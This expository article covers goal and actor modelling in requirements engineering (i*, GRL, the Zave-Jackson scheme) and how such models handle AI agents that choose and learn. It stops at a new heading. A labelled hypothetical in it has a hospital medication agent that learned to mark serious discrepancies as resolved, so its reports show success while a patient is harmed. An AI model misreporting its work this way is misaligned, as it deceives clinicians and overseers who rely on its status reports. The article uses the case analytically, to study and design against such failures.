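# Actors with their own goals in requirements engineering: autonomy, learning and responsibility

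## What are actors, goals and responsibility in requirements engineering?

Requirements engineering is the branch of software and systems engineering that works out what people want from a system, what environment it will operate in, and what it must do there. It produces a specification, which developers use to build or change the system. Jureta (2015) points out in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* that a specification can be a short to-do list, a set of supplier contracts or a body of formal statements for automatic checking. A system's stakeholders are the people and organisations it affects. The stakeholder intention is what they want the system to bring about, whether or not anyone has written it down.

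Some models in requirements engineering use one concept, the actor, for any person, organisation or machine that they represent as having goals and some choice in how to reach them. A nurse, a hospital and a booking program can all be actors in the same diagram. A goal model shows the goals, how they break down into smaller ones, and who is to achieve each. Researchers developed these models in the 1990s, mostly with human organisations in mind. The models now also have to cover AI agents, meaning software built around a learned model that plans and acts with tools.

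Yu, Giorgini and colleagues argue in *Social Modeling for Requirements Engineering* that analysts should ask who wants a system, and why, before asking what it should do. Users often cannot put their needs into words, or they misjudge what is technically feasible. When they do name something concrete, it tends to be a piece of technology, which is already half a solution, perhaps to the wrong problem. A new system also changes relations between people in ways that a list of functions does not show. It may speed up one person's work while adding to another's, and those who lose badly by it may stop using it or even sabotage it.

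Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, shows why analysts can't rely on the older textbook rule that requirements state *what* a system does and designs state *how*. How a whole system works determines what its components must do, so the line between the two moves with the level of detail. A "how" can also be a good requirement, as when a customer insists on Java because it has only Java programmers to maintain the software. The words "write it in Java" could express that customer's need or just a developer's habit, so the analyst has to know who is asking and why.

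### Domain, specification and requirement

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, places requirements in the world outside the machine. In his lift example, the customer wants the car to come to the floor when someone presses a button, but the control software can only switch a motor and read a sensor at each floor. Jackson calls such events and states, in which the machine and its surroundings both take part, shared phenomena. Facts about the equipment connect them to what the customer wants. The car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting. The floor sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. So software that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch below floor level, which is close enough.

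The lift involves three kinds of statement. The requirement *R* is a condition in the world that stakeholders want the machine to make true. The domain assumptions *D* describe how the world behaves regardless of the machine. The specification *S* lays down what the machine does, in terms of shared phenomena only. The three should stand in this relation:

*D*, *S* ⊢ *R*

In words: *R* follows from *D* and *S*, with no further knowledge of the world. (Jackson writes *E* for the domain assumptions, and other authors write *K*.)

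Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson turned this into a test of when requirements engineering is finished, in their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". When it comes to requirements, as Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, puts the paper's message, the environment is "the only thing". The test has five conditions, which Jureta quotes in full:

1. The customer has accepted *R*, and *R* covers everything the customer wants from the project.
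2. Someone has checked that *D* is true of the environment.
3. *S* puts no constraints on the environment, mentions nothing the machine has no part in, and does not refer to the future.
4. A proof leads from *D* and *S* to *R*.
5. A second proof shows that *D* and *S* do not contradict each other.

The fourth condition is worthless without the fifth. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a specification that contradicts itself would "satisfy" every requirement. People check the first two conditions less formally than the rest, by asking and looking, and no proof can repair a mistake made there.

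Easterbrook works through a case of exactly that kind, which he takes from Jackson. Reverse thrust helps an aircraft to brake after landing and is very dangerous in the air. The control software cannot sense "moving on the runway", so the engineers use sensors that pulse when the wheels turn:

- *R*: reverse thrust is available when, and only when, the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- *S*: reverse thrust is available when, and only when, the wheel sensors pulse.
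- *D1*: the sensors pulse when, and only when, the wheels turn.
- *D2*: the wheels turn when, and only when, the aircraft is moving on the runway.

Together, *S*, *D1* and *D2* imply *R*. But if the aircraft touches down lightly on a wet runway and slides without its wheels turning, there are no pulses, and the software keeps reverse thrust off, as *S* requires. *R* then fails even though the machine meets *S*. No amount of testing the software against its specification would find the fault, because it is in *D2*.

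Something like this happened to a Lufthansa flight at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Reverse thrust and spoilers failed to deploy at first touchdown, the aircraft overran the runway and caught fire, and two people died. Easterbrook calls the failure to deploy a major factor among several. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, says only that the accident "might have resulted" from the false assumption about the wheels. The case is therefore a good illustration of how the scheme fails, but weaker evidence about what caused the accident.

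Another of Easterbrook's cases is a door that opens with a password, where the requirement *R* is that only authorised people get in. The argument from the specification *S* to *R* assumes that people keep their passwords to themselves. That may hold in an office, but in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the same correct software lets anyone in. Van Lamsweerde calls such assumptions *expectations*. They prescribe how some part of the world should behave, but the machine cannot enforce that behaviour. He distinguishes them from domain properties, such as physical laws, which hold whatever anyone wants. An analyst has to ask what the people concerned are trying to do, because whether an expectation holds depends on it.

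The scheme has two further limits that matter for what machines do now. It treats *R* as either met or unmet, but stakeholders also want systems to be safe, fast or easy to use. These are quality goals, also called softgoals, which a system meets to a degree. The scheme also gives no ground for choosing between two specifications that both entail *R*. Jureta argues that choosing the better one is a different problem from the one Zave and Jackson defined, because it requires comparing specifications, while they test each one separately.

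The other limit concerns learning. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses the scheme for systems whose behaviour comes partly from training data. Nobody has written *S* out in full for such a system, and *D* contains unstated assumptions about how closely the world resembles the data. Requirements can then hold under one set of domain conditions and fail under another, equally legitimate set. When Bennaceur and colleagues varied the scenes in a driving simulator, an automated braking system failed to brake properly in some cases with child pedestrians, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather.

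### From processes to actors

For a long time, requirements models offered few ways to represent people's reasons, partly because the models grew out of programming. Mylopoulos (2019) observes in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering* that the field developed methods for programming first and then adapted them for analysis. Structured programming came before structured analysis, and object-oriented programming before object-oriented analysis. Analysts therefore described hospitals and insurance offices with concepts that programmers had devised for programs.

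A process model, such as a data flow diagram, shows activities and what passes between them. Anyone who draws one assumes that the steps can be known in advance and will happen as drawn. Object models relaxed these assumptions a little. An object keeps its own data and answers requests, so the designer of one part need not know how another works inside or set a single sequence for the whole. But an object still does what its definition prescribes whenever something calls on it. Yu and colleagues consider both kinds of model part of a mechanistic view, in which the world is "fully knowable and predictable". This view fits a payroll program but describes the people in a payroll department poorly.

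The next change came with goal models, which record what someone wants separately from the means of getting it, so one diagram can show several ways to reach the same goal. The designer no longer has to know the right procedure at the outset. KAOS, for example, is a method that refines goals until a single person, device or program can be responsible for each one. In most goal-oriented methods, though, all the goals are modelled from the analyst's viewpoint, and the analyst chooses among the alternatives.

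In i*, the notation that Eric Yu introduced in his doctoral thesis, every goal belongs to an actor, who also chooses how to pursue it. An actor's autonomy is its freedom to make that choice within limits that others set. Analysts cannot observe an actor's goals directly, so they infer them from indirect evidence and may be wrong. Yu and colleagues add that the designer of a new system has only limited knowledge of the actors already around it, and limited control over them. Actors are connected by dependencies, in which one actor, the depender, relies on another, the dependee, for a goal, a task, a resource or a quality. The depender is vulnerable because a dependency can fail. Delegation means giving another actor a goal to achieve, permission to act, or both.

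Yu and colleagues describe actors as having wants and intentions for pragmatic reasons, and set aside whether any particular actor truly has them. Modelling a program as an actor therefore doesn't imply that it has a mind. An actor in a model also doesn't have to be an AI agent in the software. In *Agent Orientation as a Modelling Paradigm*, Yu argues for modelling the world this way separately from using agents to build programs.

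### A hospital discharge

Both uses apply to AI agents, because the software that the model represents as choosing does select its own steps. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) describes such a system, which prepares patients to leave an acute hospital ward. The system is a worked example on paper, and no hospital in the paper runs it. An orchestrating AI agent divides the job among three others. The medication agent reconciles the patient's health record with the pharmacy records. The scheduling agent deals with insurers' authorisation portals and books outpatient appointments. The discharge agent drafts the instructions the patient will take home. The orchestrator looks for conflicts between their results and passes unresolved ones to clinical staff, and a clinician signs off before anything is final. None of the AI agents may sign a discharge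 order, send instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order.

In Arora and colleagues' specification, success means that every medication discrepancy is resolved or escalated, the discharge is complete, and the clinician has signed. They also want the system to justify its use by cutting discharge delays and reconciliation errors by at least 20% over 90 patients.

The following failure is invented and does not come from the paper, which has pharmacy records but no pharmacist. Suppose the medication agent has learned from past cases that they close faster when it marks small discrepancies as resolved. Nobody wrote that rule. One patient's discrepancy was not small, but the agent marked it as resolved, so the summary that reached the clinician omitted it. The clinician signed, the pharmacist missed an error they might have caught, and the patient was harmed.

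According to the record, this case met the whole success condition, because no discrepancy was open, the discharge was complete and the signature was there. The AI agents took none of the three forbidden actions. Here *R* was that the patient should go home on the right medicines, and the orchestrator's *S* was to send the draft on once each discrepancy had the status "resolved" or "escalated". *S* leads to *R* only on the assumption that a discrepancy with the status "resolved" has in fact been resolved. Like the assumption about wheels and runways, this one links *S* to *R* and was false, but for a different reason. The runway was wet by chance, whereas the medication agent made the status unreliable through its own way of reaching its goal.

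Jackson allows the behaviour of one part of a system to be filed under *D*, because the line between machine and environment depends on what someone is building. For the developers of an operating system's kernel, the other programs on the same computer are part of the environment. For whoever specifies the orchestrator, the environment includes the medication agent, as well as the clinician and the pharmacist, whom the design expected to notice what the software had missed.

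The question "Who was responsible for the harm?" can have several meanings. *Assigned responsibility* is the duty, fixed beforehand, to see that the system meets a goal, such as the clinician's duty to check the draft before signing. *Causal responsibility* means having contributed to the outcome by acting or failing to act, as the medication agent and the pharmacist both did. *Accountability* is the duty to explain the outcome to someone entitled to ask, and to face the consequences. *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. It might fall on the hospital or a supplier, but not on the medication agent, which has no money and no standing in court.

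## How does a model show an actor that chooses for itself?

The medication agent in the discharge example had a goal, two ways of reaching it, and a learned preference for the quicker one. A process chart of the ward would show only a box labelled "reconcile medication". To show the choice, an analyst has to record what each actor wants, what its alternatives are, and what would make it prefer one of them. Eric Yu designed i* for this purpose in the mid-1990s. Other researchers then adapted it so freely that newcomers found it hard to learn. Its users eventually agreed on a common core, which Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff (2016) describe in the *iStar 2.0 Language Guide*.

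### What makes something an actor

Yu, in *Towards an Agent-Oriented Approach for Requirements Engineering in the Digital Era*, gives the i* actor four properties:

- It is *intentional*: it has goals, beliefs and commitments.
- It is *autonomous*: it is free to choose among alternative ways of achieving its goals.
- It is *social*: it depends on other actors, and they depend on it.
- It is *strategic*: it chooses the alternatives that are in its own best interest.

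The list includes beliefs because an actor can be wrong about the world. An actor's "own best interest" is not always selfish, since its goals can include the welfare of others.

Autonomy is the property that makes the analyst's work hardest. In *Agent-Oriented Modelling*, Yu asks analysts not to rule out any behaviour, because an actor's goals and relationships hint at what it will do but don't guarantee it. Analysis is still useful because of the actor's sociality. Yu argues that an actor can break its commitments but will suffer the consequences, so its behaviour is largely predictable even if the details are not.

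That argument applies better to people than to software. A pharmacist who lets errors through may lose a job. Nothing comparable happens to the medication agent unless somebody has built a penalty into its training or is watching closely enough to switch it off. An analyst therefore has less reason to expect an AI agent to keep its commitments merely because others rely on them.

The notation does not distinguish between human and software actors, and the analyst describes both from the outside, by the goals they seem to have. Yu took this approach partly from the AI researcher Allen Newell, who had proposed describing machines by their goals, separately from their programming. The approach lets the analyst postpone deciding what to automate. One diagram can represent both a ward where a pharmacist reconciles the medicines and a ward where software does it.

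### Ordering dinner

In i*, the type of a dependency shows how much the actor you depend on can decide for itself. Yu explains that if you want someone else to cook your dinner, you can hand over a recipe, or you can employ a chef and leave the cooking to the chef's judgment. You depend on another person either way, but the chef has much more to decide than someone following your recipe.

| Type of dependency | What the depender settles | What the dependee decides | At dinner |
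|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result | How to reach it | Dinner is ready, by whatever means the chef likes |
| Quality | An attribute to achieve well enough | How to achieve it | The meal is tasty and healthy |
| Task | The activity and the way to do it | Details within those limits | The cook follows your recipe |
| Resource | The thing to supply | Almost nothing | The grocer delivers the vegetables |

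The grocer is an addition to Yu's example. Dalpiaz and colleagues rank the types by how much freedom they leave. Goals and qualities leave the most, tasks leave less, and resources leave the least.

Two of the rows need qualification. A task dependency still leaves room for choice, because a task in i* is a constraint and never a complete list of steps. A recipe that includes "season to taste" is a normal task. A quality dependency leaves the standard open as well as the method. In Yu's telemedicine example, a patient treated at home wants a flexible treatment plan. The healthcare provider offers different ways of making it flexible, and the patient judges whether the result is flexible enough, so they work out what "flexible" means as they go along. An AI agent that never asks the depender what counts as good enough in effect sets the standard on its own.

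Dependencies often run in both directions, and the types can differ. Yu works through the case of an office that introduces a program to schedule its meetings. A meeting's organiser depends on the program for a goal, getting the meeting a date, and does not care how the program finds one. The program depends on the organiser for a task, entering the range of dates by a fixed procedure. So the program has more freedom here than its user. The organiser still depends directly on the participants to attend, and wants personal assurance from the important ones, because the organiser, not the program, has a stake in their coming.

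### Opportunity and vulnerability

Every dependency benefits the depender but also makes it vulnerable. The meeting organiser no longer has to collect dates from everyone, but has no meeting if the program fails. The benefit and the vulnerability are inseparable because both come from someone else doing the work. Giving that actor more freedom tends to increase both. A chef who decides everything may make a better dinner than your recipe would have, but may also serve you something you are allergic to.

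Yu suggests three checks on whether a dependency is safe to rely on. The dependency has *enforceability* if the dependee needs something from the depender in return, directly or through others. It has *assurance* if other dependencies on the same actor give more confidence that the actor will deliver, and *insurance* if the depender has a back-up.

Enforceability is weak in the hospital because the medication agent has nothing to lose. Insurance is weaker than it appears. A clinician signs and a pharmacist might notice an error, but the clinician depends on the orchestrator for a summary, and the orchestrator depends on the medication agent for the status of each discrepancy. The back-up therefore relies on the actor it is supposed to back up. A diagram of these dependencies can show this problem before anyone knows why the medication agent might go wrong.

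### From the outside and from the inside

The *Strategic Dependency* view is the diagram for that kind of tracing. It shows actors and the dependencies between them, but nothing inside the actors. For each dependency, it shows who depends on whom and for what. The analyst can add which of the depender's goals gives rise to the dependency and how the dependee plans to deliver, or leave both blank when nobody knows yet.

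In the *Strategic Rationale* view, the analyst draws goals, qualities, tasks and resources inside each actor and joins them with links. The *refinement* link, which breaks a goal or task into smaller ones, expresses choice. An AND-refinement requires the actor to achieve every part, while an OR-refinement requires at least one. In the running example of Dalpiaz and colleagues, a university student can book a trip by getting the separate parts booked, by booking a bundle, or by doing both.

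An OR-refinement shows that an actor has alternatives, but gives no reason for preferring one. The reasons are in the *contribution* links, which run from the alternatives to the qualities the actor cares about. There are four strengths:

- *Make*: enough evidence that the actor achieves the quality.
- *Help*: weak evidence in favour.
- *Hurt*: weak evidence against.
- *Break*: enough evidence that the actor fails to achieve it.

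Hiring a chef might help the goal "tasty" and hurt the goal "cheap", while cooking for yourself does the reverse. So someone who cares about money will cook. The analyst can work this out without writing "this person cooks" in the model.

Contributions can also show what the modeller does not yet know. Yu models a patient who could have either patient-centred care, with a personal medical record that the patient controls, or provider-centred care. Patient-centred care contributes positively to privacy and to a normal life, but Yu labels its contribution to quality of care "unknown". Yu treats this as a reason to break "quality of care" down further until someone can judge it.

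Two rules of iStar 2.0 are important for modelling machines that choose. First, once an actor depends on another for one of its elements, the analyst may no longer refine that element in the depender's part of the diagram, because how to achieve it is left to the dependee. Second, refinement and contribution links may only join elements that the same actor wants. The hospital's "safety" and the medication agent's "safety" are therefore separate elements, even if they have the same name, and no contribution link can run from what the agent does to what the hospital cares about. The model can show that effect only through a dependency, so the effect is missing if the analyst forgets to draw one.

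Tropos extends these concepts to software development. Developers start from the actors in an organisation, add the planned system as another actor, and then divide that system into smaller actors that they design in detail. According to *GORO 2.0*, a paper that develops an ontology (a systematic account of concepts and their relations) for goal-oriented requirements, Tropos also introduced the concept of *capability*, an actor's ability to define, choose and carry out a plan for a goal. This concept lets a modeller distinguish the alternatives an actor is able to take from those that are only theoretical.

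### How one choice affects everyone else

With the links in place, an analyst can work out how one actor's choice between alternatives affects every actor's goals. On a small diagram, this can be done by hand. The analyst marks the chosen task as satisfied and the alternatives as denied, then follows the links upwards. An AND-refined goal is satisfied if all its parts are, an OR-refined goal if at least one is. Contributions raise or lower the satisfaction of qualities. A dependency passes the result from the dependee to the depender, and the process continues inside the depender.

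When one side helps a quality and another hurts it, someone or something has to decide the outcome. *Evaluating Goal Achievement in Enterprise Modeling* (Horkoff and Yu, 2009) proposes an interactive procedure for this, whereas many earlier methods were fully automatic. Another option is to use numbers, as the Goal-oriented Requirement Language (GRL) does.

GRL descends from i*, and the International Telecommunication Union made it part of a standard in 2008. *Combining Goal modelling with Business Process modelling* (Amyot, Akhigbe and colleagues, 2022) describes how the push came from industry. The telecommunications company Nortel wanted a way to describe new wireless services without committing to one company's network, and another company, Mitel, suggested adding goals. In GRL a contribution can be a whole number from -100 to 100. The analyst can also rate, from 0 to 100, how important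 each element is to the actor that holds it. Amyot and Mussbacher, in *Development of Telecommunications Standards and Services with the User Requirements Notation*, use GRL to compare locations for a wireless service in a network. The service provider cares about cost and even more about performance, while the vendor wants a system that can evolve. No location satisfies everyone, and the model shows who would lose out with each one.

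GRL does not prescribe how to combine the numbers. The ITU standard gives its evaluation algorithms as examples in an appendix, and Amyot (2015) counts seven such algorithms for GRL in his teaching material. A score therefore means little unless the modeller also states which algorithm produced it.

### The discharge in numbers

Suppose the medication agent has found a discrepancy between the patient's record and the pharmacy's. It can escalate the discrepancy to a member of staff or mark it as resolved. The following numbers are invented. Escalating contributes +75 to safety and -50 to speed, because a person has to look at it. Marking it resolved contributes -50 to safety and +75 to speed. Both actors accept these figures, and they differ only in how much weight they give to each quality. The medication agent, which has learned that cases close faster without escalation, gives safety 0.2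 and speed 0.8. The hospital gives them 0.7 and 0.3. (In GRL's own units these would be importances of 20 and 80, and of 70 and 30.)

The score of an alternative is the sum of its contributions, each multiplied by its weight. For the medication agent, escalating comes to

0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × (-50) = 15 - 40 = -25

and the other scores follow in the same way:

| Alternative | Safety | Speed | Score for the medication agent | Score for the hospital |
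|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | +75 | -50 | -25 | +37.5 |
| Mark resolved | -50 | +75 | +50 | -12.5 |

The medication agent marks the discrepancy as resolved. The hospital depends on the agent for safety and speed, and it receives -50 for safety and +75 for speed, which it values at -12.5 overall. If the agent had escalated the discrepancy, the overall value to the hospital would have been +37.5.

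An analyst could easily draw the same diagram but give the medication agent the hospital's weights, because the hospital commissioned the software, the specification puts safety first, and nobody wrote down "0.2". In that model, the medication agent escalates, the hospital gets +37.5, and every dependency is satisfied. The actors, tasks and contributions are all correct, but the prediction is the opposite of what happens. The model shows the divergence only if it contains the weights the machine acts on.

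A rough estimate of those weights from the machine's past decisions would be enough unless the two weights are nearly equal. If an actor gives safety the weight *w* and speed 1 - *w*, escalating scores 125*w* - 50 and marking resolved scores 75 - 125*w*. The scores are equal at *w* = 0.5, so the actor escalates if *w* is higher and doesn't if it is lower. An analyst who estimates *w* as 0.3 when it is really 0.2 still predicts the right choice, but one who estimates 0.55 when it is really 0.45 predicts the wrong one.

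The dependencies can also hide the problem. Suppose the analyst had drawn only one, a goal dependency for "discrepancy closed". Both alternatives close the discrepancy, so the hospital's goal is satisfied either way. Contribution links cannot cross from one actor to another, so the hospital's part of the diagram does not show the damage to safety. This is roughly what happened in the original example, where the record showed complete success.

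In a weighted sum, enough speed can make up for any loss of safety. A hospital that would refuse such a trade should model the safety requirement as a goal that is clearly either met or unmet, such as "a pharmacist has seen every change of dose", rather than as a quality. Alternatively, it could replace the goal dependency with a task dependency that specifies which discrepancies the medication agent must escalate, but it would then give up some of the benefit of an actor that decides for itself.

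### Roles and the Agents that play them

In the example, the hospital expects one set of weights and the software has another. In i*, the two sets belong to different actors, although they seem to describe one. i* defines a *Role* as an abstract set of expectations, such as "medication reconciler", and an *Agent* as the concrete person, organisation or machine that fills it. A PLAYS link connects the Agent to the Role. iStar 2.0 has no separate PLAYS link and uses the more general *participates-in* link instead.

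The separation lets an analyst compare candidates for a Role. Yu's *Agent-Oriented Modeling for the Age of AI* uses the example of a wellness app, which now plays the Role of recording physical activity with its sensors, a task its user once did by hand. The choice between the app and another human being for the Role of nudging the user to exercise depends on the context, and Yu would settle it by trying it out. On the ward, a pharmacist and the medication agent could both be candidates for the Role of medication reconciler.

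An Agent may fall short of its Role. People have always treated roles partly as ideals, and Yu expects the same to be true of roles given to probabilistic systems. To show a shortfall, the analyst draws the Role and the Agent as two actors inside a larger one, with dependencies between them, and propagates satisfaction values through the whole model. If the Agent falls short, a dependency is marked as unsatisfied.

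In the discharge example, the Role of medication reconciler has the weights 0.7 and 0.3, and the Agent that plays it has 0.2 and 0.8. The Role depends on the Agent for the safe handling of discrepancies. Because the Agent marks the discrepancy as resolved, this dependency receives -50, and the failure passes to everyone who depends on the Role. If a careful pharmacist played the Role instead, the dependency would receive +75 and speed would receive -50, so the hospital can see what it would gain and lose by replacing the Agent. If the analyst had drawn only the Role, which is tempting early in a project when no product has been chosen, the diagram would have shown how the job should be done rather than how the Agent does it.

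The proposal does not fit neatly with iStar 2.0, the agreed core of the language. Yu wants to use is-a links to sort Agents into kinds, such as those that learn and those that don't. iStar 2.0 forbids is-a links between Agents because an Agent is a concrete individual and cannot be a special case of another. To show that this medication agent belongs to a class of learning systems, a modeller has to extend the language or use a plain actor.

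### An AI agent system drawn in i*

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yijun Yu, 2026) applies i* to software of this kind. (Yijun Yu and Eric Yu are different researchers.) The model has five actors. The user depends on the agent system to carry out tasks, find information and communicate. The agent system depends on a model provider for its reasoning and on tool providers for its actions, such as running commands or searching the web. The operator depends on the agent system for security, monitoring, cost control and compliance.

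The user deals with the agent system, but much of what that system decides depends on another company, the model provider. If the provider changes its model, the agent system may start choosing differently even though its own developers have changed nothing. Drawing the provider as a separate actor shows this dependency, which a single box for "the AI" would hide.

Yijun Yu is interested in qualities that affect many parts of a program at once. The method, which goes back to a 2004 paper, looks for a pattern called a V-graph: a functional goal, a quality goal, and a task at the bottom that contributes to both. Each V-graph points to a concern that programmers would otherwise handle separately in many places. They can instead put it in one module, an *aspect*, and apply it wherever the program needs it. AI agents have tasks in which many such concerns meet. Calling the language model affects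 four qualities: security, cost, reliability and observability, meaning how well people can follow what the software does. Tasks in the 2004 case study, a media shop, usually affected at most two.

The case study is ZeroClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. The latest version examined has 200 files and 135,651 lines of code. Yijun Yu derived 28 V-graphs from a model with eight functional goals, then searched the code for the concerns they indicated. Code for security and authorisation appeared in 104 files. Three independent pieces of code limited how often the software may act, and their error messages differed. In a trial reconstruction with eight tool functions, one aspect replaced about 195 lines of this code with eight lines.

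The concerns that appeared in the goal model but not in the code are more interesting for requirements. Yijun Yu lists an audit trail of the software's actions and a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the language model will read. The second version of the code also lacked a way to track the cost of using the language model, but by the fourth version 42 files dealt with it. The developers arrived at this need independently, which is some evidence that the goal model identified real needs.

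The result about prompt injection is less certain. The same paper mentions that the fourth version of ZeroClaw gained "new prompt injection defenses", so the result probably means that the defence lacked a proper module of its own. The file counts are also rough, because they come from searching for strings such as "auth" and "deny", which can appear for other reasons. The paper also covers only one framework, modelled by one author, who grants that other analysts might find different V-graphs.

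The model does represent a drawback of control that specifications often leave out. Restricting the agent system to approved files, commands and websites contributes strongly to security and safety, but negatively to capability. However, the qualities used to evaluate the agent system are those its operator and users want from it. None of them represents a preference that the underlying language model picked up in training. Like a model of the discharge example with the hospital's weights, it is useful for finding missing safeguards but cannot predict that the software will prefer to avoid them.

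### Can people read and build these models?

All of this assumes that analysts can draw such diagrams and that stakeholders can read them, but the evidence on this is thin. *An Empirical Evaluation Roadmap for iStar 2.0* (López, Aydemir and colleagues, 2016) reviews earlier work, most of it on the use of i* in industry. Elahi, Eric Yu and Annosi used i* to trace how knowledge passed between people in a software maintenance organisation, and concluded that practitioners did not use some of its constructs. Carvallo and Franch modelled systems made up of people and technology, and found some of the models too complex to read and modify. The review gives no participant numbers or error rates for either study, so we cannot tell from it how common these problems were. Still, Yu invented i* and Franch helped to write iStar 2.0, so neither had an obvious motive to make the language look difficult.

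Amyot reports similar experience from the classroom. Students generally understand when to use rough labels and when to use numbers, but they pay little attention to the difference between goals and softgoals, or between intended effects and side effects. Amyot also emphasizes the Strategic Rationale view more than the Strategic Dependency view because it is "easier to sell". These are one teacher's impressions, not experimental results. If the Strategic Dependency view is harder to sell more widely, that is a problem, because it shows the dependencies through which one actor's shortfall affects another.

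Hassine and Alshayeb (2019) observe in *Measuring Goal-Oriented Requirements Language Actor Stability* that goal models of real systems quickly become large and complex. The ZeroClaw model stayed readable because it left out nearly everything, showing only five actors and eight functional goals for a program of 200 files.

The framework's defenders have several answers, one of which is iStar 2.0. It cuts the language down to a core that teachers and toolmakers can share, and it lets a modeller open only the actors that matter. When iStar 2.0 came out, it was still unclear whether this helped. In their plan, López and colleagues list eleven qualities still to be tested, including whether people can understand the models, how fast they learn, whether the language works for large problems, and whether the benefits are worth the effort. They connect their focus on practical qualities with the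 limited adoption of i* in industry.

Amyot and colleagues answer by pointing to about two decades in which dozens of researchers and practitioners have used GRL with process models, for purposes that include checking compliance with regulations and improving hospital procedures. One of their examples is a hospital system for reporting incidents such as a wrong dose of medication, where the goal model records why each step exists and whom it serves. Their evidence consists of broad counts from the literature and their own experience, and several of them developed the notation. It shows that capable people can use these models productively, but not whether an ordinary project team would do better with them than with a list of requirements.

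Yu and colleagues concede that the evidence for social modelling is still early, and that projects will need evidence that it scales up and gives analysts new and valuable insights. Yu also calls current frameworks, including i*, "ill-equipped" to analyse how AI is changing relations between people. Among other things, Yu finds that they lack any account of how an actor learns.

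## How can a model represent an actor that learns?

The medication agent marked discrepancies as resolved because it gave safety a weight of 0.2 and speed a weight of 0.8. An analyst can put those weights into a goal model, but i* has no element that records where they came from. Goal models developed alongside software whose reasoning people wrote. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) points out that KAOS and Tropos assume the engineer writes the reasoning by hand. Under that assumption, an analyst who wonders why a program prefers one alternative can ask its programmer.

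That doesn't work for a learning actor, because its behaviour comes partly from data or experience and nobody wrote it down in full beforehand. The analyst can still estimate the actor's preferences from its past decisions, but the estimate holds only until the next round of training, and it doesn't show who would have to do what to change those preferences.

### Perceiving and acting

Yu's *Requirements Engineering for Actors-with-Learning*, a short 2021 paper in the CEUR Workshop Proceedings, distinguishes two meanings of "model". A requirements model comes from people's knowledge and describes a system they want to build, whereas a machine-learning model comes from data and describes the world as the data recorded it. Yu places both on a cycle borrowed from the study of human cognition, in which a mind perceives the world, forms knowledge from its perceptions, and acts on that knowledge.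 Machine learning covers the half from perception to knowledge, and conventional software design the half from knowledge to action.

People complete this cycle in about 300 milliseconds. Conventional software takes far longer to complete the first half because developers have to interview experts and then rewrite the program. Software that learns from data can complete that half in close to real time.

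The original i* covers only the second half, in which an actor has goals and chooses among means. Yu wants actors in i* to cover both halves, without requiring the analyst to decide early whether a person or a machine does the learning. If a pharmacist reads the ward's error reports each month and rewrites the medication agent's instructions, the pharmacist and the software form one actor with learning, although only the pharmacist learns. An analyst can already ask how accurate this actor's picture of the ward is, whether it is biased, and how soon it will go out of date.

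Yu also suggests new types of dependency. When a hospital wants to know which discrepancies are dangerous, it can depend on a supplier for a learned model or for the model's predictions:

- *The model.* The hospital runs it on its own computers, so the patients' records stay in the building. It can also test the model on old cases before relying on it.
- *The predictions.* The hospital sends each case to the supplier and receives an answer. The supplier keeps the model secret, and the hospital has to trust the result.

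The choice affects how much the hospital can find out about a preference like the medication agent's. If the hospital has the model, it could run a thousand old cases through it and count how often the software escalates. If it only buys predictions, it can try the same test by sending the cases to the supplier, but the supplier may change the model the following week.

The actor that produces the learned model can consist of several actors, who find the data, clean it, choose an algorithm, train the model and test it. Yu points out that the data may carry biases that reflect the interests of these actors.

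### Who taught the medication agent?

*Agent-Oriented Modeling for the Age of AI* uses specific links to represent how an actor learns. Yu writes "A LEARNS-THRU B" when B contributes to A's learning, and "A DEVELOPS-THRU B" when A gains abilities because B programs or instructs it. Learning relies on examples, while development relies on explicit concepts and rules. Both links also apply to people. Someone who follows a written exercise schedule has developed in this sense, while someone who has picked up the habit of regular workouts has learned.

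In Yu's wellness app, the Role of reminding a busy user to move LEARNS-THRU a process that finds patterns in that user's activity. The Role also DEVELOPS-THRU the app's developers, who depend on experts in health behaviour to tell them what makes a good reminder. The analyst can split one product into a Role that learns and a Role that acts on what the first has learned, and examine each Role's dependencies separately.

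Three further elements connect an actor to the physical world and to time. A *sensor* is a variable the actor reads before deciding what to do, and an *actuator* is a variable it can set. A *time frame* is the horizon or repeating cycle within which the actor makes its choices. For example, a project manager decides within the span of a project, but the person who plays that Role may also consider their whole career.

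Nothing so far explains how the medication agent acquired its habit, so suppose the following. The supplier trained it on two years of the hospital's closed cases, and scored it by how quickly it closed each one. The model might then contain these elements:

| Element | Who or what | Effect on the habit |
|---|---|---|
| DEVELOPS-THRU | The supplier's programmers | They provided the statuses "resolved" and "escalated", with nothing in between for "probably harmless" |
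| LEARNS-THRU | The supplier's training process | It rewarded short closing times |
| Dependency of the training process | Ward staff, for the old cases | Staff often checked small discrepancies by phone and left no note, so the data show quick closures without the checks |
| Dependency of the training process | Hospital managers, for the measure | They asked for shorter delays |
| Sensors | Status and closing time | The agent receives no information about the patient after discharge |
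| Actuator | The status field | The orchestrator treats whatever the agent enters there as fact |
| Time frame | One case, lasting a few hours | The harm appears days later |

Nobody in this table wanted the agent to hide errors. The managers had a sensible aim, the ward staff did their checks, and the programmers delivered what the contract described. The agent's habit of hiding errors came from the combination of these things, so it would be hard to find by questioning any one of the people involved. The table also shows possible repairs. The supplier could add a sensor for corrections that pharmacists make after discharge, and extend the time frame to a month so that those corrections count.

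Yu leaves open how learning takes place so that the links fit both people and machines. An analyst therefore cannot calculate the 0.2 from the diagram, or tell whether the missing notes did more damage than the reward for speed. Finding out would take an experiment, such as training the agent again with a different score.

Yu's scheme is also only a proposal. Yu leaves a settled notation, formal semantics, reasoning algorithms and tools to future work, and has not decided whether LEARNS-THRU should have a meaning that software could reason with. The paper illustrates the links with a wellness app but reports no trial in which analysts used them on a project.

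### Why learned behaviour departs from the goal

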